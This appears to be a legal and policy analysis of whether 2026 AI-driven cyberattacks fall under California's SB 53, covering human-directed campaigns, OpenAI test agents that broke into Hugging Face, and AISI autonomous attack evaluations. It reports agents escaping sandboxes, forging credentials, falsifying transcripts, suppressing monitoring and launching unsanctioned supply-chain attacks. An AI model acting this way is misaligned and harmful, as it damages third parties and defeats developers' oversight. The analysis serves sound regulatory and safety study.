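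| 1,200-website campaign (2026) | Probably human | Model | Model | Not stated | Not confirmed | Not stated |
| exploit_agent (2026) | Probably human | Model | Model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

People are still most clearly involved at the start and end of a campaign. Anthropic reached the same conclusion from its 2026 cases, in which people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. This is to be expected, because the operator cares which ministry's mail they read, or whether the ransom arrives, but probably does not care which of a victim's servers the model tries first.

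The middle stages have changed more. In GTG-1002, the model found a weakness and a person approved the break-in, but no person gave that approval in exploit_agent or, apparently, in the 1,200-website campaign. The model was already doing the early reconnaissance in 2025.

Even in campaigns that people direct, software may choose the individual targets. In an August 2026 campaign against customers of PaperCut, a maker of print management software, attackers used language models to compile the target lists, according to Information Age. In GTG-10007, each round of automated scanning added targets for the next. The attackers still decided what kind of organisation to look for, but software produced the names. A developer that cites the choice of victim as proof of human oversight would have a weaker case if a person had chosen only a country and an industry.

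### The three readings applied to the campaigns

The next table shows whether the conduct item would cover each campaign if the harm were large enough and the model qualified as a frontier model. The last column covers harm separately, because no reading of the human oversight condition can make up for insufficient harm.

| Campaign | Broad reading | Decision-based reading | Protective reading | Harm threshold |
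|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Not covered | Probably not covered, because a person directed the work | Covered | Far below on the known demands |
| GTG-1002 | Not covered | Probably not covered, because people approved the main steps | Covered | Not shown; no published estimate of losses |
| GTG-20006 | Not covered | Probably not covered, though the unattended jobs are arguable | Covered | Not shown; no published estimate of losses |
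| GTG-50014 | Not covered | Uncertain; depends on how far operators understood and directed the thefts | Covered | Not shown; no published total |
| 1,200-website campaign | Not covered, but the argument is weak if the operator only gave short orders | Probably covered | Covered | Not shown; Reuters could not determine whether the attackers stole data |
| exploit_agent | Not covered, but the argument is weak | Probably covered for the break-ins | Covered | Not shown; no published victim count |

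No campaign is covered under the broad reading, while every campaign is covered under the protective reading, so only the harm threshold would separate a notable case from a trivial one there. The choice between the broad and decision-based readings mainly affects the newest campaigns, and a developer assessing those would have to choose between the two.

The exploit_agent result is less certain than the table may suggest. A person decided in advance that the software should attack whatever weakness it found, and fixed the order of the steps. A developer could compare this to the detailed plan that makes an unattended attack look human-directed. But the model had to work out what the flaw was and how to exploit it, and nobody reviewed its work before the launch. In GTG-1002, the model also found the flaws and wrote the attack code, but a person decided whether to use it.

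The number of decisions required supports the same conclusion for the 1,200-website campaign. At four to six decisions per target, as in GTG-1002, an operator would have made 4,800 to 7,200 decisions if every intrusion had run to completion. The real number would be lower because most attempts failed, but it is hard to see how a few short messages could have conveyed even a tenth of those decisions.

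The developer might not be able to see any of this. Anthropic found that several groups had run their attacks on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. In GTG-1002, the attackers' software wrote many of the requests to the model. A user's reply in a log may therefore be a person's decision, a program's automatic answer or a message from someone who has stolen a hospital's account. Whether a human was overseeing the attack depends on which of these it was.

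### Whether the human part is shrinking

The most automated hacking campaigns probably lack meaningful human oversight, even though people direct them. In 2025 Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented large-scale attack carried out without substantial human intervention, though people still gave a handful of approvals for each target. A year later Google and NorForge described break-ins with no human approvals, or almost none. Google's analysts expect human involvement to fall further as the tools and models improve.

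This may not describe hacking in general, because Anthropic said it had selected its most notable and novel cases, and AI developers and security companies have a commercial interest in striking findings. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes three operations that the security company TrendAI investigated in October 2026. One ran 44 agents through a structured process against at least 19 organisations. In the other two, a person used AI to plan attacks or write tools, so older ways of working evidently continue alongside the new ones.

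Agents' reports of success also need checking. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon, which captured activity from ARTEX agents on its decoy systems, could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. The GTG-1002 operators had to check the model's work for the same reason. Someone trying to steal a particular government's files has more reason to keep checking than someone attacking a thousand websites, who loses little from a failed attempt and can tolerate many false claims. Espionage groups may therefore keep people involved for longer than criminals do.

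### Whether the harm depends on human involvement

The harm from a cyberattack does not seem to depend much on whether a person was involved. Anthropic treated autonomy and harm as separate matters in its 2026 report, and said that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it described. Autonomy makes an operation faster and cheaper and lets one person attack more victims. Each victim's loss depends on other things, such as what the compromised system controls and how valuable its data is.

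The extra victims do not necessarily bring an attack closer to the threshold, because the harm must come from a single incident. The roughly 100 successful breaches in the 1,200-website campaign would have to cost an average of $10 million each to total $1 billion, and a developer could argue that they were 100 separate incidents. Cheap, unattended attacks on many small targets are the most likely to meet the human oversight condition but the least likely to meet the harm threshold.

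Attacks on a shared supplier differ because one break-in can reach many organisations. The ShinyHunters affiliate took data from about 200 customers through one software provider. The FBI linked ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which it said enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK reported that this figure counts sign-in attempts, not confirmed breaches. Such an attack could plausibly cause very large losses in a single incident. Its reach would come from the supplier's position and would be the same if a person had approved every step.

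## Attacks by AI agents that no person ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. As far as the published evidence shows, nobody at OpenAI was exercising meaningful oversight of the attack. The agents also evaded the company's control. The attack therefore fits both the conduct item and the evasion item, but it fell outside SB 53 because it did far too little damage. The other 2026 attacks without an operator seem to have fallen outside the law for the same reason.

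### What the agents did

OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published a report on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the attack, the company's systems and its response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

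OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program inside an isolated environment and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards that restrict hacking in its public products, to measure their full ability. A highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

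The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that Artifactory, the service they used to install software packages, also let them leave messages for one another and had a flaw that let them reach the internet. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

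On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day agents uploaded datasets built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, and later uploaded others built to make the servers run commands. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. They ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets, copied four private code repositories, and took private data and credentials.

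OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained each flag. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The lack of malice probably doesn't matter for the conduct item, since breaking into a company and copying its data is a cyberattack in ordinary usage. It matters more that the agents picked the target themselves, and that many joined in after recognising that the attack lay outside their task.

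### What people at OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's staff had several chances to discover what the agents were doing, some of them weeks before the attack.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no action at the time |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to communicate | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
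| 5–7 July | Artifactory had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Nothing that revealed the attack, while agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

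The agents had reached the internet eleven and a half days before the last alert, and had first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers more than eight days before it.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and traffic on the message board fell sharply late on 13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The connection between OpenAI's agents and the intrusion emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

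Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier alerts as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company is the only source for the details of what its staff knew. According to Mission Local, Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it investigated the failures. Anyone judging whether the staff's oversight was meaningful would want the records of the 27 June decision, including who made it and what they had read.

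### Whether OpenAI's involvement was meaningful oversight

OpenAI chose the tasks, built the test environment, ran monitoring software, kept detailed logs and could shut everything down. A developer in this position might argue that this amounts to human oversight.

Designing the test is the weakest of these grounds for finding human oversight. A criminal who tells a model to attack a company has probably not overseen the attack just by ordering it, and OpenAI's staff did not even order this one. The network limits were a precaution that did not involve anyone watching the agents. Monitoring software alone is not human oversight, but a person who responds to its alerts may be overseeing the model.

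Investigators later used the logs to reconstruct the attack from more than a thousand transcripts, but nobody used them to affect it while it was happening. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintained that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, so the two findings may concern different records.

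The power to intervene is a better argument, because supervision does not require constant action. But a supervisor has to know roughly what is going on. OpenAI could have ended the tests on 11 July, but nobody there knew of a reason to. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring of models' written reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The developer's argument would be much stronger if that system had been running and an engineer had read the alert and let the agents continue.

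Something like that happened on 27 June, when people saw that agents were communicating without permission and using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network, and decided not to stop the run. If the run had caused a disaster that evening, OpenAI could have argued that it had human oversight, because a person knew about the conduct, could have ended it and chose not to. That defence would be as awkward as saying that an analyst who ignores a live attack is overseeing it.

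The June decision came too early to count as oversight of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that broke in belonged to tests that OpenAI launched after rebuilding Artifactory, and they escaped through a different flaw. The shutdown of 5 July was an intervention in the earlier activity, but it didn't give anyone control over what happened a week later. A court that asked who influenced the steps leading to the harm would find that no one at OpenAI had.

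The agents did supervise one another. One sent hundreds of assignments, and the group developed conventions for telling others to hold or stop. But the condition concerns *human* oversight, so supervision among agents, however well organised, does not affect whether it is met.

The three readings of the condition lead to much the same conclusion, that the attack had no meaningful human oversight. Under the decision-based reading, the agents made every consequential choice, and nobody was watching with enough understanding to stop them. Under the broad reading, OpenAI could argue that its part in creating and running the test was oversight, but that strains the word. The protective reading is the most favourable to a developer here because OpenAI's monitoring, unlike a criminal's direction, was meant to keep the models within limits. But the monitoring gave nobody useful information during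 the attack.

A fair test of meaningful oversight is whether a person had enough information and power, in time, to change what the model did. If oversight were meaningful only when it succeeded, no catastrophic attack could have had meaningful oversight, and the condition would have no effect under the protective reading. During the attack, OpenAI's staff had the power but lacked the information.

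On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure obtained root access, meaning full control, on an underlying server almost four hours after the first alert. Responders eventually stopped them. On a literal reading, that was a meaningful human intervention, so the whole episode would fall outside the conduct item even if the agents had already done enormous damage. As with a victim who disconnects a server, it makes more sense to ask whether anyone intervened before the harm, because otherwise a developer could take an attack outside the conduct item by ending it late.

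### Why the evasion item applies anyway

OpenAI was both developer and user during these tests, so a model that evaded OpenAI's control falls under the evasion item. The agents bypassed OpenAI's network limits, forged credentials and gave themselves administrator accounts. Responders later deleted 22 of those accounts, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and began rebuilding a compromised cluster. No jailbreak or outside attacker was involved, which rules out the argument that a person evaded the controls.

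A model can evade control even when its developer can still shut it down. A developer could argue that it never lost control because it could always switch the tests off, as OpenAI did within hours of investigating the July alert. But for more than a week the agents did things that OpenAI had tried to prevent, and OpenAI did not know that it needed to stop the tests.

A developer could use the same defense against both items. Suppose it argues that an engineer knew of an escape and allowed it to continue. If a court accepts that as meaningful oversight, the conduct item does not apply, and the developer will also argue that a model acting with permission is not evading anyone. The better view is that the model evaded control when it broke through the barrier, whatever someone decided later. On that view, the human oversight condition hardly matters for agents that break out of a test, because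 the evasion item covers them with or without oversight.

### The other incidents

The evasion item is harder to apply if a developer leaves a way out open by mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Engadget described the models as having broken out of their test environments, while Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. The difference matters legally because a model that defeats a barrier has evaded control, while one that uses a connection left open by mistake may have obeyed its instructions and attacked a real computer instead of a simulated one.

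The conduct item and its condition would then matter more. Suppose an engineer follows such a test closely, reading and approving the model's commands, but believes that the target is a dummy when it is a real organisation. The engineer is far more involved than anyone at OpenAI was in the attack on Hugging Face, but is mistaken about the most important fact. This probably counts as meaningful oversight of a cyberattack under the broad reading, but probably not under the decision-based reading, because the engineer never decided to let the model attack anyone. If nobody followed the test, the condition would be met as clearly as it was in the Hugging Face attack.

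Little is public about the remaining cases. Mission Local reported that Meta's systems had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems. It also cited Reuters reporting that linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

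| Incident (2026) | Was meaningful human oversight absent? | Does the evasion item apply? | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Probably | Yes | Not met |
| Claude models in three organisations | Depends on who was following the tests | Depends on whether the models defeated a barrier | No sign that it was met |
| Meta systems in outside organisations | Not stated | Not stated | No sign that it was met |
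| OpenAI agents and a German website | Not stated | Probably, if the agents had left a closed environment | No sign that it was met |
| OpenAI models and Australian government data | Not stated | Probably, if the agents had left a closed environment | No sign that it was met |

There are probably other cases. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK cautioned that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

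### Harm, and the four kinds of reportable incident

The harm threshold applies whichever item an attack fits. Nobody has reported an injury from the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's report doesn't estimate Hugging Face's losses. Investigating the attack, replacing credentials and rebuilding servers cost money, and the stolen source code had some value, but nothing published suggests total losses near $1 billion.

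Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident therefore clearly do not fit. For example, OpenAI lost control of its models, but without the death or injury that the law requires.

The fourth kind, a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, requires no harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* left it out when describing the reporting rule. Mission Local mentioned deceptive behaviour but summarised the rule as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. SB 53 excludes only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI.

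The agents deceived OpenAI's systems in several ways. They used a forged token to obtain administrator rights, disguised a software image as one that OpenAI trusted, and worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts. OpenAI can reply that most of this deceived software rather than people, since it found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. But the rule refers to subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring", and most of a developer's controls are software. The forged token fits those words better than the attempts to cheat the graders do.

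The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could quote OpenAI's report, which calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". OpenAI could point out that the research model was not for release and that the tests ran without the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, it found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. But the definition includes risks from a developer's internal use of a model, and the agents did their damage during such use.

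The human oversight condition does not defeat this argument, because the increased risk could fall under the evasion item. OpenAI arguably should have reported the incident, though a court could reasonably disagree about how much it increased the chance of a billion-dollar attack. If the administrator-level compromise that responders found on 5 July was enough to trigger the duty to report, the 15-day deadline was 20 July, a day before OpenAI told the public. If the duty arose only from what OpenAI learned on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

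A later discovery may be a clearer example. According to the lawsuit, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Whether the state has received a report about it is confidential.

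### The state's position and Wiener's response

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He also said that no human had directed the intrusions, so he evidently did not think the attack fell outside the law because of human involvement. He is right about harm, but that does not settle whether the attack was an incident of the fourth kind, which has no casualty or damage threshold. The detailed evidence that agents had tampered with their transcripts came out more than two weeks after he spoke.

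Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either.

Senator Wiener did not dispute the state's reading. He told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", his vetoed bill. That is plausible, since SB 1047's reporting duty covered some actions a model took without being asked. His complaint is therefore about the reporting threshold, and he did not blame the human oversight condition. Governor Newsom has since asked state agencies how to extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents.

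Lowering the harm threshold for reports would have changed the outcome for these attacks, but deleting the human oversight condition would not have. The RAISE Act would not have helped either, even if it had been in force, because it uses the same threshold and the same four kinds of incident.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, after serving the company with an investigative subpoena in October. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 parties the state has yet to name. The complaint makes two claims, and published accounts do not describe either as a claim under SB 53.

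The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is for public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

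A claim that a business practice is "unlawful" can rest on a breach of another statute, so the first claim could in principle rely on SB 53. IBTimes UK and the Associated Press mention no such breach. The choice of laws makes sense if the state expected trouble meeting SB 53's harm threshold, since neither law it pleaded requires 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But Bonta is seeking only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so he would have to prove 400 violations to get $1 million from one defendant. He also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

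The case does not depend on the human oversight condition, but oversight is central to it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape while assuring the public that its tests were under constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also accuses the company of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI had written in August that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

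Evidence from the case could matter in a later dispute about SB 53. OpenAI may want to show that capable people were watching its tests, to answer the allegation that it deceived the public. In a case about a more destructive attack, a developer could use similar evidence to argue that the conduct item did not apply. If the state had to concede that staff had been paying close attention, it would have difficulty arguing that the item did apply. Neither law in the present case requires a court to define "meaningful", but the court may have to decide what OpenAI's staff saw, what they understood and whether they could have acted sooner.

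OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the suit.

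## Testing in advance whether a model could attack without oversight

Because catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk", a developer assessing a new model must estimate whether it could do great damage in an attack that nobody meaningfully oversees. A court judging a past attack can study the logs to find out who was watching, but the developer must make its estimate without knowing who the operators will be or how closely they will follow the model's work.

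Developers and outside testers gather evidence in two ways. In an autonomous attack evaluation, they give a model a target and a goal and leave it to carry out the attack from start to finish. In an uplift study, they measure how much better people do with the model than without it, for example by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools.

Only autonomous evaluations directly test the human oversight condition, because in an uplift study a person makes decisions throughout. A model could greatly increase what human hackers achieve and still pose no catastrophic risk in the statutory sense. Uplift studies are still indirectly useful under the decision-based reading, because if beginners break into systems they do not understand, their approval of the model's steps probably provides little meaningful oversight.

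### Simulated attacks from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well models can attack simulated company networks on their own. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model starts with access to the network and must steal passwords, move between machines and take data from a protected internal database, using Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

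Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model did better and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

In December 2026 AISI published results for a harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts.

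| Published (2026) | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None; average of 16 of 32 steps |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10; average of 22 steps |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
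| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in these counts mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 2 complete attacks in 10 for GPT-5.5, one fewer than AISI's figure in May. The change on Zero Energy, however, is too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in a later comparison that The Decoder reported, but it never solved Zero Energy. The two newer models solved it every time.

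In every test, people chose the goal, provided the tools and gave the model a starting position. AISI wrote that it had "explicitly directed" Mythos Preview to attack. But nobody chose the model's route or approved its individual steps. The tests therefore resemble the ten-hour attack whose operator gives one instruction and goes to bed, and that attack probably meets the condition under the decision-based reading.

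The networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these limits and also reports that AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards.

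A mistake in Zero Energy's setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but they skipped part of the attack. The result is good evidence that a model can take over this kind of network once it has a foothold, but weaker evidence that it can get in from the internet unaided. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

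Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A developer would find it hard to call such an attack unforeseeable after that statement.

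### What a test can tell a developer about the condition

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model needs expert direction to attack real software. Staff gave the model a goal, source code and common research tools, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. Experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or influence the model's research.

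The model produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours and one on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the released version. They asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours.

Read literally, the condition would not be met in this test, because capable people were supervising. But a forecast depends on whether the model needed them. It apparently did not need them for the operating system, so an operator who was not watching could have got the same result. For the browser, a person noticed a problem and sent the model back to solve it. Without that person, the model might have stopped with an attack that did not work on the version of the browser people use.

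Irregular, a security company that tested the same model, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Like all these tests, Irregular's were limited because they measured success on tasks, not economic loss. Taking over a network of 20 machines is far less serious than causing $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so a developer has to use scenarios to relate test results to damage on that scale. OpenAI's scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences".

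A model's failure to complete a test attack is also weak evidence that it is safe. AISI found that models kept making progress as it let them process more tokens, up to the highest limit it tried, and expected more tokens to help further. It also reported that capability can jump between versions of one model, as the two sets of results for Mythos Preview show. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a developer's models could fall short of a threshold at one annual review of its framework and far exceed it by the next.

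Once a model can complete a serious attack from one instruction, its developer cannot plausibly assume that every operator will supervise it, and the 1,200-website campaign suggests that some will not. Under the decision-based reading, the condition therefore rules out much less in a forecast than in a judgement about a past attack. It still excludes models that can attack only with a skilled person's help.

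Under the broad reading, however, choosing a victim counts as meaningful human oversight, so evidence that a model can carry out an order by itself does not show that the condition would be met. The developer would need to know whether the model might attack without any order.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI tested for this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and published its findings on 28 September 2026. It placed models in a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the responses of the outside world, so no real system was at risk. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. The idea came from real cases, including one in AISI's own testing, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued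 an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

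Clearer instructions sharply reduced the behaviour but did not end it. In AISI's pre-release testing, the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly, according to the system card OpenAI published earlier that month. These counts are not directly comparable with the 29.2% figure, but AISI also reported in its later post occasional complete attacks after restricting the scope to listed local systems.

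The model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

A request for permission is a decision point only if a person answers it, so an automated reply provides no human oversight under the decision-based reading, even if it looks like consent in a log. Under the broad reading, a developer might argue that whoever wrote the automatic reply had delegated the decision, but that person had set an exercise with limits and had not approved an attack on anyone else's software. There is a strong case under all three readings that such an attack lacked meaningful human oversight.

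The main doubt is whether the model believed the victims were real. It often considered whether it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the setting. If it attacked only when it knew nobody could be hurt, the rate would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. However, OpenAI noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had attacked after wrongly concluding that their real surroundings were simulated. A model that makes this mistake can still harm real victims.

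A developer also has to decide how far its normal safeguards reduce the risk. A risk assessment of OpenAI's public product may take into account its standard safeguards, which are designed to block this behaviour. They are less relevant to internal testing with safeguards off, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began.

### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed scales that rank how independently an AI agent works. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who mostly watches. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, which suits the human oversight condition because a very capable model can work under close direction. The last column of the table below applies the decision-based reading to an attack run at each level.

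| User's role | What the person does | Would the attack meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and makes the decisions | No |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | No |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | Probably not |
| Approver | Answers requests for permission or help in risky cases | Depends on what the person understood and could refuse |
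| Observer | Can watch the agent and stop it | Yes, unless the person follows the attack and could stop it |

The two highest autonomy levels, approver and observer, can each include attacks with and without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators were approvers who made real choices. An attack whose approver answers "yes" to every vague request is on the same level but may meet the condition. At the observer level, the agent is as autonomous as the scale allows, but an observer who understands the attack as it unfolds may still be supervising it.

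Victor Mayoral-Vilches's *Cybersecurity AI: The Dangerous Gap Between Automation and Autonomy* (2025) introduced a scale for hacking tools that runs from level 0 to level 5, full autonomy. He placed the "autonomous" security-testing tools of the time at levels 3 and 4, with level 5 still an aspiration. Those tools could carry out complex sequences of attacks but needed people to review unusual cases and make strategic decisions.

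On this scale, an attack at level 5 would usually meet the condition. An attack at level 3 or 4 usually would not if a person made the strategic decisions. But the scale rates what a tool can do, while the laws apply to what happened in an incident. Someone can leave a level 4 tool running without reviewing anything, although it will make more mistakes. The attack would then lack human oversight even though the tool is supposed to have it.

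Neither scale converts easily into a yes-or-no test. Both measure degrees of autonomy, while the condition is not met if there is any meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An attack can also move between levels, as GTG-20006 did when a person chose the victims and scheduled jobs later copied their files. Rating the whole campaign at one level would hide the part that contributed most to the harm. Scales are more useful before release, when a developer can use them to state which ways of using a model it has tested.

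### What developers' frameworks cover

The largest developers' frameworks do not limit their cyber categories to attacks without human oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main set of safety rules, comes closest to doing so in how it measures danger. A model reaches its "Critical" cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level.

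OpenAI uses evidence of autonomous ability to decide when safeguards are needed, but it applies them whether or not a human attacker is directing the model. In an account of its preparations for the model, OpenAI said it must guard against both malicious users and unauthorised acts by the model itself. Its system card describes assessing how much the model helps people, including whether it reduces the expertise, time or cost of an attack for both small and well-resourced groups.

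OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has separate risk tiers for "cyber offense" and "loss of control". It also has a tier for harmful manipulation, which is not one of SB 53's three items. The EU code names the same four broad risks as OpenAI's tiers, so a company writing one document for both has a practical reason to go beyond SB 53's definition.

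Anthropic likewise treats sabotage and loss of control as separate from cyber risks in its account of its SB 53 framework, which suggests that its cyber category is meant to cover more than models acting by themselves.

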